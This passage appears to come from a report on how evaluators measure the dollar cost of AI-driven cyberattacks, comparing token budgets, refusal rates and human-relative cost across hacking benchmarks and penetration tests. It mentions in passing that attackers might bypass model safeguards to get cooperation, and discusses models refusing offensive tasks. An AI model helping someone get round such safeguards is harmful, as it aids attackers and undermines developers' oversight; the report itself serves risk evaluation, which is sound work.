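The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the task set in May, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the estimate probably extends beyond what the tasks can measure directly. But separate tests on 291 tasks by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

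Without the lower limit, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. This is a good reason to use a low limit for measuring trends, but a higher limit is needed to test whether a model has reached a threshold that prompts safeguards.

### Dollar caps and refusals

Evaluators can also set the limit in dollars. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. Each model made three attempts per challenge, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then rescored the same attempts as if the cap had been $0.80, counting an attempt as failed once its spending passed that amount.

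The lower cap affected some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% of the challenges within $0.80 and 74.4% with the full budget of $2.10, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 91.5% to 94.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore trailed GPT-5.5 by 35.9 percentage points at $0.80 and by 19.6 points at $2.10.

| Model | Cap | Success rate | Refusals in 117 attempts | Published cost per solve | Expected cost per success (calculated) |
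|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 | – | – |

The published costs are about three times the expected cost per success. Each appears to be the spending on all three rounds of attempts divided by the average number of challenges solved in one round. If the spending totals covered only one round, the average attempt by Opus 4.8 would have cost $2.43, which exceeds the cap.

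Extra successes were more expensive at the higher spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model. Raising the cap added about $18 in spending and 12 successes, or roughly $1.50 per extra success, compared with an average of $0.34 per success at the lower cap. Extra spending helped this model much less on defensive work. Doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 on a set of security investigations raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

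The last two rows reflect the models' safeguards rather than their skill. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt before taking any action. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%, but it scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Kassianik and colleagues note that other conditions may also have changed between the runs. Even so, the original score greatly understated the model's ability.

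Refusals cost almost nothing, so they can also make a model look cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol solved very little, but its refusals gave it the lowest cost per success in the table, at 14 cents. Evaluators should report refusals separately and calculate the cost of an attack from runs in which the model cooperates. An attacker might get that cooperation by bypassing the safeguards or passing an account check, and no developer controls access to an open-weight model.

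### Spending on a better agent

An attacker can also spend money on improving the agent before using it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a Princeton University study, found that eight hours on one high-end AI chip, at a cost of under $36, improved an agent's performance on a set of capture-the-flag tasks by over 40%.

Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes the five methods tested. Two simply gave the agent more attempts or more steps per attempt. The other three were rewriting the instructions after failures, training the model on its own successes and reorganising how the agent worked. Rewriting the instructions showed the most potential. None of the methods needed expert knowledge, because the agent could tell from the tasks when it had succeeded.

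The attacker spends this $36 only once. Suppose it raises the success rate from 10% to 14%, and each attempt still costs $1. The cost per success falls from $10 to $7.14, so the attacker recovers the $36 after 13 successes. The models in the study are now old, and the same methods may help current ones less. But the calculation shows why an evaluator's cost per success can overestimate the cost to an attacker who plans many attacks.

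### Who could pay for large budgets

At the prices AISI paid, it is hard to argue that high limits exceed what real attackers would spend. An attacker with $1,000 could afford about 100 attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens. If each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%. Irregular considers attacks costing $100 or even $1,000 to be within reach of non-state groups with limited resources.

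*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts potential attackers into five financial tiers, based partly on what past attacks cost. The lowest tier has under $1,000 and the next has up to $50,000. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell into these two tiers. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Zhang puts the Conti ransomware gang's campaigns in the $1 million to $10 million tier.

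The objection is more convincing for the largest budgets. AISI mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild an existing program from scratch. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, with no discount for stored text, 1 billion tokens would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A ransomware gang could pay for many attempts, but a small group in the second tier might afford only one.

Evaluators have two rules for when to stop spending. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, at which more spending no longer lets the model solve new tasks. Irregular would instead tie the limit to what the relevant attackers can afford. AISI's rule gives no stopping point for the capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Irregular's rule does give one, but evaluators have to update it as prices fall, and they will stop too early if they underestimate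 the attackers' means.

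## Comparing AI cost with the cost of a skilled person

Whether $224 is a low price for a successful attack depends partly on what the attacker would otherwise pay. An expert who charges $150 an hour and needs ten hours for the same job would cost $1,500. The human-relative cost is the human's cost divided by the AI's, which here is 6.7. A value above 1 means the AI is cheaper.

This ratio is one of several measures that METR describes in its review of capability metrics. They all come from two curves, one for a person and one for an agent, that show the score reached for each amount of money spent. The score can be a speedup, a share of tasks solved or a chance of success.

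### Four measures from two curves

Write s_H(x) for a person's score after spending x dollars and s_A(x) for the agent's. The inverse, s_H⁻¹(s), is the amount a person has to spend to reach score s. As an invented example, suppose that a person gains one point per hour and charges $100 an hour, while the agent's score grows with the square root of its spending:

s_H(x) = x/100

s_A(x) = 0.4√x

| Spending | Human score | Agent score |
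|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 4 |
| $400 | 4 | 8 |
| $1,600 | 16 | 16 |
| $2,500 | 25 | 20 |

The agent is ahead at small budgets and behind at large ones, which METR considers typical of most tasks today.

To get a time horizon, an evaluator fixes the agent's budget and asks how long a person would need to match its score. With $400, the agent scores 8 points, which take a person 8 hours, so the horizon is 8 hours. With $1,600, it scores 16 points and the horizon is 16 hours. The horizon is s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)), converted from dollars to hours. METR's published horizons use a simpler version in which each task has a single pass mark.

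For the human-relative cost, the evaluator fixes the score instead:

human-relative cost = s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s)

Four points cost $400 from the person and $100 from the agent, a ratio of 4. The ratio falls to 2 at 8 points and to 0.8 at 20 points, where the person is cheaper.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget:

expenditure horizon = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

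Here it is $1,600, where the curves cross.

The saving against a human is the largest gap between what the agent spends and what a person would have charged for the same score:

saving = max {s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x}

The first $400 spent on the agent produces 8 points, which would cost $800 from a person, so the saving is $400. Beyond that point, each extra dollar buys more points if spent on the person. Someone with $1,000 would do best to spend $400 on the agent and $600 on the person, for a total of 14 points. The agent alone would score 12.6 and the person alone 10.

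Some of these measures stop working once AI outperforms people at every budget. Suppose a new agent gains one point for every $10, however much it spends. The curves never cross, so the expenditure horizon has no finite value. The saving has no maximum, because it grows by $9 with every dollar spent on the agent. The time horizon can still be measured (40 hours for a $400 budget), but only if evaluators have tasks that long, and it doesn't show how much cheaper the agent is. The human-relative cost is 10 at every score. METR concludes that this ratio is the only one of its human-based measures that remains useful here, though it is undefined for a result that no person can reach.

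This makes human-relative cost the best candidate for a warning indicator. For a task that an agent either completes or fails, such as a simulated break-in, the ratio's denominator is the expected cost per success.

### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

In July 2026, METR (2026) tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight high-end AI chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest does not involve hacking, but developers' safety frameworks also track the ability of AI to improve AI.

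METR first estimated what people's progress had cost. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending about 142 hours on a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours spent on each record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's totals were about 37% below the contributors', so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave around 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

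The estimate is very uncertain. The correction factor is based on six records, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while the model's estimate was about seven. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that an average record took, according to the interviews. The estimate also omits the time of people who tried but never set a record, and the research that contributors borrowed from published papers. Early records, which relied heavily on borrowed ideas, cost only about $200 per 1%.

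METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 and up to five days each to improve on a record from March 2026. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran the agents' solutions many times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

Some of this progress was of little use. The contest's maintainer would have rejected several changes as too closely fitted to the finish line. METR estimates that acceptable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. If only those changes are counted, the expenditure horizons could be no more than about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

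The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and reverses the order of the two models. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR spent on any run, so using it assumes that the agent would have made little further progress. The human-relative cost of a given speedup would change only tenfold, in proportion to the human cost. Because human costs are so hard to estimate, this is another reason to prefer this measure for a warning indicator.

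METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made little difference to the contest, where people had done an estimated $250,000 of work. But the study is already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the study omitted Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and developers have since released stronger models.

A later study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), found a much larger advantage for AI. It set eight new AI research problems and allowed each attempt 40 hours of computing on one chip. The models and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, only designing experiments and interpreting the results while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs,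 including pay at $119 an hour. The human-relative cost was therefore about 32, for a result at least as good in computing efficiency.

Newer models explain only part of the contrast with NanoGPT, because both studies tested Opus 4.8. In TasteVal it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human attempts. A run cost an average of $190 for the AI models, plus up to $100 for chip time. Opus 4.8 therefore came close to human performance at about a thirtieth of the cost, although the confidence interval for its efficiency is wide (0.45 to 1.78). On NanoGPT, the same model fell behind people after $3,300 of spending. The NanoGPT code had already been through 78 rounds of improvement, some of them with AI, and most of the easy gains were probably gone. The TasteVal problems were new and could be scored quickly and clearly. Evaluators therefore can't safely assume that a model's cost relative to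 humans on new problems will be similar on problems that have already been worked on heavily.

### Does AI cost more per hour on longer tasks?

METR's time horizons have grown quickly. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At $150 an hour, 27 hours of human work costs about $4,000, but the horizon does not include the cost of running the agent.

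In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that rising costs might explain part of the trend toward longer time horizons. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human time. If horizons and the cost of an attempt both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost of an attempt grows faster than horizons do, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

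METR's total testing bills couldn't be used to answer the question, because METR often keeps spending long after a model has stopped improving. Ord instead used a METR chart that showed how each model's time horizon grew with spending. He marked each curve's sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Returns at the saturation point are a tenth of those at the sweet spot, a threshold Ord acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

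The agents' hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3 at the task lengths where they were most cost-effective. The best human rate was $120 an hour. The agents' hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its final plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The total was therefore about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, nearly 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long.

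The most expensive case was o3, at $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, or $525 per attempt. An agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, so each success would cost about $1,050, while a person would charge $180. The human-relative cost, which is the person's cost divided by the agent's, is then 0.17.

But Ord doubted these prices. METR seems to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an earlier model, and the true costs could be several times lower. At a quarter of the price, a success with o3 would cost about $260, still more than a person would cost, but at a tenth it would cost less. Some models also gave their answers only at the last moment, which distorted the ends of their curves.

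The chart is good evidence that a model costs more per hour as it approaches its limit. The evidence that hourly costs rise from one generation of models to the next is weaker. Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs even at their sweet spots, but he calls the correlation weak, and it comes from a small selection of models. He did not plot hourly cost against release date.

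Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* responds to Ord by separating two reasons an AI agent's bill may grow. The agent may be doing a longer task, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would charge. Suppose an older agent spends $12 on a one-hour task and a newer one spends $48 on a four-hour task. If a person charges $120 an hour, both agents cost a tenth as much as the person, so the larger bill has not made AI less competitive. If the newer agent needed $240, it would cost half as much as the person. Progress that relied on raising this ratio would soon run out, because the agent would end up costing as much as the person.

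Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost. It allows for exceptions, such as AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably cost much more relative to human labor. Redwood's charts use invented data, so they help explain the question but are not evidence for an answer.

AISI has measurements that bear on it. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI compared the human expert time with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve the task. The relationship roughly followed a power law:

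tokens needed ∝ (human expert time)^a

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1.0, a task 40 times as long needs 40 times the tokens, and the cost per human hour stays the same. If a is 0.7, it needs 40^0.7, or about 13 times the tokens, and the cost per human hour falls to a third. Both calculations assume a constant price per token. On these figures, AI does not become more expensive per hour on longer tasks, and may become cheaper.

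Other figures from AISI cast some doubt on the exponent. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute. Going from 9,000 tokens to 1 billion over that range would require an exponent of about 1.5, so the cost per human hour would rise with task length. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it gave these figures, so the exponent is best treated as provisional.

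Ord's finding can hold even if the exponent is right, because the two analyses measure different costs. AISI counted only the cheapest successful run for each task, from whichever model did best. Ord looked at each model near its own limit, where it often fails. Suppose a task 40 times as long needs 13 times the tokens in a successful run, but the success rate drops from 90% to 30%. Each success then takes three times as many attempts on average, so the expected cost per success rises about 40-fold and the cost per human hour stays the same. If the success rate drops to 10% instead, the cost per human hour triples.

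The same task can therefore cost much more with the first model able to do it than with a later model that can do it easily. If an evaluator reports the ratio of AI cost to human cost only for the hardest task a model can do, the model will look uncompetitive, while an average over easy tasks will hide how expensive its newest abilities are. Reporting the ratio at several task lengths avoids both problems.

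### Whose wage and whose hours

Calculating the human side of the ratio requires an hourly wage. METR assumed $150 for NanoGPT, based on a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000, while Ord's chart used $120 and Jaffe and Sherburn used $119. These rates are similar because they are all for well-paid technical staff, but the person an attacker would otherwise employ might earn $30 an hour or $500. Since the human-relative cost is proportional to the wage, a ratio of 10 at $150 an hour becomes 2 at $30 and 33 at $500. Evaluators should publish the hours and the wage separately, so that readers can substitute a rate that fits the attacker they have in mind.

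The human hours are often estimates, especially for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its set from 14 to 31. But Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had to guess the human times more often for long tasks than for short ones. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At $150 an hour, that range is $800 to $9,900 of human work. Cost comparisons with humans are therefore least reliable on the long tasks that matter most for serious attacks.

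Even measured times depend on who does the work. METR says its times are probably longer than a professional would need in their own job, because the people it hires, like freelancers or new employees, start without any background on the project. These people are therefore a reasonable comparison for an outsider attacking an unfamiliar network, but a poor one for an insider or a group that has studied its target for months.

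METR's times also leave out people who fail, which usually makes the human look cheaper. Suppose three experts complete a task in 4, 8 and 16 hours, and a fourth gives up after 20. METR would use the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 8 hours. But an employer who paid all four would get three successes for 48 hours of work, or 16 hours each. The AI's expected cost per success includes its failures, so the comparable human figure in this example is 16 hours, twice METR's.

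TasteVal has a similar flaw. Its human baseline is the best attempt at each problem, but the $9,123 is the average cost of a single attempt. If each of the 24 experts attempted one of the eight problems, there were an average of three attempts per problem, which together cost about $27,000. An employer who can't tell in advance which expert will do best would have to pay about that much to get the best attempt.

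Some attackers can't hire an expert at any wage. Many professionals would refuse to help with a crime, and a criminal may struggle to judge whether a willing one is competent or trustworthy. For these attackers, the useful measure is the AI's cost in dollars. An agent that costs twice as much as an expert would have a human-relative cost of 0.5, yet it could still make an attack possible for someone with money and no skilled contacts. A warning indicator therefore needs to show the AI's cost in dollars as well as the ratio. The ratio matters most for groups that already employ experts and could expand their operations by using AI to replace or supplement them.

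### Costs beyond tokens

The token bill can be a small part of the total cost. In the NanoGPT runs, experiments on rented chips made up around 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. METR thinks a better-designed setup would have cost much less. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a small change in how they stored repeated text cut one agent's token bill to about a fifth without affecting its measured performance.

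People also have to set up the agent, supervise it and check its work. Let c be the average cost of running an attempt, v the cost of human supervision and checking per attempt, p the success rate, K the one-off cost of the setup and n the number of successes over which the user spreads it. Then

AI cost per success = (c + v)/p + K/n

Suppose an expert would complete a task in 8 hours for $1,200. An agent attempts the same task at a cost of $10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. A person who earns $150 an hour spends 15 minutes on each attempt and has already spent 20 hours setting up the agent.

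| Costs included | AI cost per success | Human-relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent only | $50 | 24 |
| Also supervision and checking | $238 | 5.1 |
| Also setup, for 10 successes | $538 | 2.2 |
| Also setup, for 1,000 successes | $241 | 5.0 |

Setup adds a lot to the cost per success when there are only a few successes, but almost nothing when there are a thousand. Supervision does not get cheaper with scale, because someone has to pay for it on every attempt. If a new agent needed no supervision, the cost per success over a long campaign would fall from $241 to $53, even if its success rate and token bill stayed the same. A warning indicator that counts only tokens would not show this drop.

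Agents need more supervision for some kinds of work than for others. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involve writing code to run its models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Supervision may cost less in hacking, where an agent can often confirm that an exploit works.

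Many users combine people and agents instead of choosing between them. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, twice the cost of an eight-hour day at METR's rate of $150 an hour, so OpenAI evidently pays for large amounts of AI as well as for its researchers. METR expects a person who uses agents well to outperform either one alone at the same cost, although it notes that people in one of its earlier experiments did worse with AI than without it. If an attacker can combine the two successfully, comparing an agent alone with an expert alone would overstate the attacker's costs.

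## Measured costs of exploits and network intrusions

In one experiment, running an AI agent cost $1.22 per program checked and $1,738 per exploitable flaw found. Published costs of hacking with AI may be per attempt, per success or per target scanned, and few come with a measured human cost for the same work.

### Scanning thousands of smart contracts

The experiment used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A flaw in one can let someone take the money directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on an exploit by running it in a simulation. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of them. But attackers don't start with a list of contracts that all have flaws, so the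 benchmark alone can't measure the cost of finding a flawed contract.

In October 2025, the team tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It selected them from over nine million by keeping only recently traded tokens with published code and at least $1,000 available to trade. GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract, for a total of $3,476, and found two exploitable flaws, a success rate of 0.07% at $1,738 per success. In the simulation, the exploits brought in an average of $1,847 each, or $109 after subtracting the cost of GPT-5's tokens.

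Two finds are too few for a reliable average. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of finds in a scan like this runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true cost per find could be from about $480 to $14,000. The $3,476 covers only tokens, not the time of the people who built the agent and filtered the contracts. However, Xiao and colleagues expect that attackers could lower the cost by filtering out many of the contracts that have no flaw, which accounted for most of the spending.

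They also report that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, in about six months. (A chart caption in the same article gives 65.8%.) They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money, but this would be true only if failed attempts became cheaper too. At the average price, the two successful attempts in the scan cost $2.44 out of $3,476, so making them 70% cheaper would save less than $2.

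Nobody measured what the scan would have cost with people, and any estimate depends on how they would work. At $150 an hour, $3,476 pays for about 23 hours of work, or 29 seconds per contract. If an expert needed an hour per contract, the human-relative cost of the whole scan would be about 120. But a person would not check every contract. An expert who went straight to promising ones and found a flaw in less than about 12 hours would cost less per flaw than the agent did. Human attackers were active in this market, since one of them independently exploited one of the two flaws four days after the agent found it.

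### Web challenges with a flaw in every site

The cost per success is far lower when the agent starts with a vulnerable target. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten small websites modelled on real security incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine. The expected cost per success, including failed attempts, was under $1 on six of these and between $1 and $10 on the other three. On those three, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of attempts at about $2 per attempt, which works out to roughly $3 to $7 per success.

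An attempt on a website cost about as much as one in the smart-contract scan, but the cost per success was at least 170 times lower because every website had a flaw, while the agent found flaws in only two of the 2,849 contracts. A low cost per success on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what an attack would cost unless the attacker already knows which targets are vulnerable.

Wiz Research and Irregular tested part of this effect by giving the agents only the web domain that hosted all the challenges and letting them decide where to look. The cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the agents no longer found all nine flaws. The search was still easy, because the domain contained ten planted flaws. The costs also exclude developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who works alongside it.

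An experienced tester had solved all ten challenges beforehand, including the one the models failed to solve, but the published results don't include the tester's hours. They do include bounties, the rewards that companies pay to researchers who report flaws. Seven of the solved challenges have bounties, which total $80,300. Solving each of the seven once with AI would cost less than $34 in total. The bounties are over 2,000 times that amount, but this ratio isn't a human-relative cost, because a bounty depends on how much harm a flaw could do, and the person who earned it may have examined many sites without finding anything.

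The article also compares a person and an agent on one real incident, where the task was to work out how an intruder had got in. The agent took about 500 actions over an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the answer in about five minutes, which would cost $12.50 at $150 an hour. Five minutes is probably too low as a human baseline, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and knew what not to try. The incident is still a useful counterexample to the prices above, because the agent never succeeded and so has no cost per success.

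### Searching major software for old flaws

Finding new flaws in heavily reviewed software costs much more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview 1,000 times, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely.

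The run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. Anyone trying to find the flaw would have had to budget for the whole search.

The cost per success also depends on which findings count. It is just under $20,000 if only the most serious flaw counts. But the search also produced several dozen other findings, and if there were 36 in total, the average cost was at most about $560 per finding. A warning indicator would need a required severity set before the search begins, because otherwise evaluators could report either number.

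A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. That figure covers finding flaws but not building exploits from them. One of the flaws was 16 years old, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack.

Neither total includes the cost of having people check the results. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate reports before it sent them to the software's maintainers. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. If a professional spent two hours on each of 36 findings, at $150 an hour, checking would add $10,800 to a $20,000 search. An attacker could skip much of this work by trying the exploit.

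The age of a flaw is a poor substitute for a human baseline. Reviewers missed this one for 27 years, but that doesn't establish how long an expert would need if paid to look for it. At $150 an hour, $20,000 buys about 133 hours, so a person who could find a comparable flaw in three weeks would cost slightly less than the agent. Carlini and colleagues give an informal comparison for exploits, reporting that the model took hours to write some that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Two weeks of an expert's time would cost $12,000 at the same rate, but without the token cost of those exploits, only speed can be compared, not price.

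### Building exploits for known flaws

Some benchmarks measure only whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The models could see how the developers had fixed each flaw. They made three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 steps per attempt.

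The average attempt cost $203.93 with Mythos Preview, $51.40 with GPT-5.5 and as little as $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model. In the main test, Mythos Preview produced complete exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws. The other eight models cost less per attempt but produced none.

Even for Mythos Preview, an exploit cost more than the $203.93 average for an attempt. Its 123 attempts cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. It typically succeeded in two of three attempts on those flaws, which suggests around 36 successful attempts, or about $700 in total spending per success.

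GPT-5.5 did better with OpenAI's own agent software. The average cost of an attempt fell to about $10, and the model exploited one flaw in an attempt that cost $17.80. If this was its only success in 123 attempts, the expected cost per success was about $1,200, though an estimate from a single success is very rough. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about a twentieth as much as Mythos Preview's, but its cost per success was probably no lower.

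Lee and Brumley limited the number of steps instead of the spending because, they argue, a dollar limit mixes a model's capability with its provider's prices. That is a good reason to avoid dollars when comparing skill, but attackers pay those prices, so judging how many people can afford an attack also requires the dollar figure. Small technical choices can change that figure. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the providers halved costs without changing the scores, because nearly all repeated text then qualified for a discount.

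The only human comparison in *ExploitBench* is the $10,000 bounty Google offers to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. This is about seven times what Mythos Preview cost per flaw exploited. But a researcher who comes second earns nothing, and the bounty doesn't show how many hours the winner worked. At $150 an hour, it would cover about 67 hours. A specialist who needed only eight hours would cost $1,200, slightly less than the model.

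The gap in capability has since closed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on *ExploitBench*. The costs from May therefore mainly show how a price per attempt can mislead, and are not a useful estimate of what an exploit costs today.

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 tasks and a two-hour limit per attempt. It reports the average cost of successful attempts separately from the average for all attempts, which lets readers estimate the cost per success. The last column assumes one attempt at each task.

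| Model | Successes | Average cost of a successful attempt | Average cost of any attempt | Expected cost per success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest cost per success even though its attempts were the most expensive. Opus 4.6 had the cheapest successful attempts but by far the highest cost per success. Opus 4.7 may have refused or given up on many tasks, since its average attempt lasted 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. That would make its cost per success look lower than its ability justifies. Mythos Preview succeeded most often, with 157 exploits, but the comparison doesn't include its cost.

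### Agents and professionals on real networks

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with people more directly in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It reported nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct.

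One version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour to run and another cost $59. The study compares these rates with about $60 an hour for a professional, which is roughly a $125,000 salary divided by 2,080 working hours. At that rate, a professional costs 3.3 times as much as the cheaper version and about the same as the more expensive one.

The comparison leaves out costs on both sides. A salary excludes benefits and overheads, and a client who hires a testing firm or freelancer will usually pay more than the tester's salary. At METR's $150 an hour, the ratios of human to agent cost rise to 8.2 and 2.5. The agent's rate covers only running the models. If someone earning $60 an hour spent half their time supervising ARTEMIS and checking its reports, the agent would cost $48 or $89 an hour, and the ratios would fall to 1.2 and 0.7. Whether ARTEMIS is cheaper therefore depends on the version used and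 how much supervision it needs.

Hourly rates also don't account for how much each side achieves in an hour. The hourly ratio probably understates the agent's advantage over the nine professionals who never reached ARTEMIS's score, and probably overstates it for the one who beat ARTEMIS. The study is still stronger evidence than the benchmarks in one respect, because people and agents worked on the same real network.

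AISI has also published the cost of finding an attack path in a real computing system. An ordinary user could have combined five steps to reach other users' work and data. One model found this path for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The larger figure is closer to what someone starting from scratch would have had to spend, although it includes trying several models for comparison. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path, which suggests that the human alternative was expensive, but not how expensive.

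### The Last Ones

AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete its cyber range The Last Ones, which is unusual in having a human time estimate. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance.

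Converting these rates into a human-relative cost requires a price per attempt, which varies widely between models. If each attempt used the full 100 million tokens at $2.30 per million, about what AISI paid for GPT-6.2 Astra in a later test, it would cost $230. The cost per success would then be $383 at 6 successes in 10 and $767 at 3 in 10. An expert who charges $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for 20 hours, so the human-relative cost would be 7.8 at the higher success rate and 3.9 at the lower.

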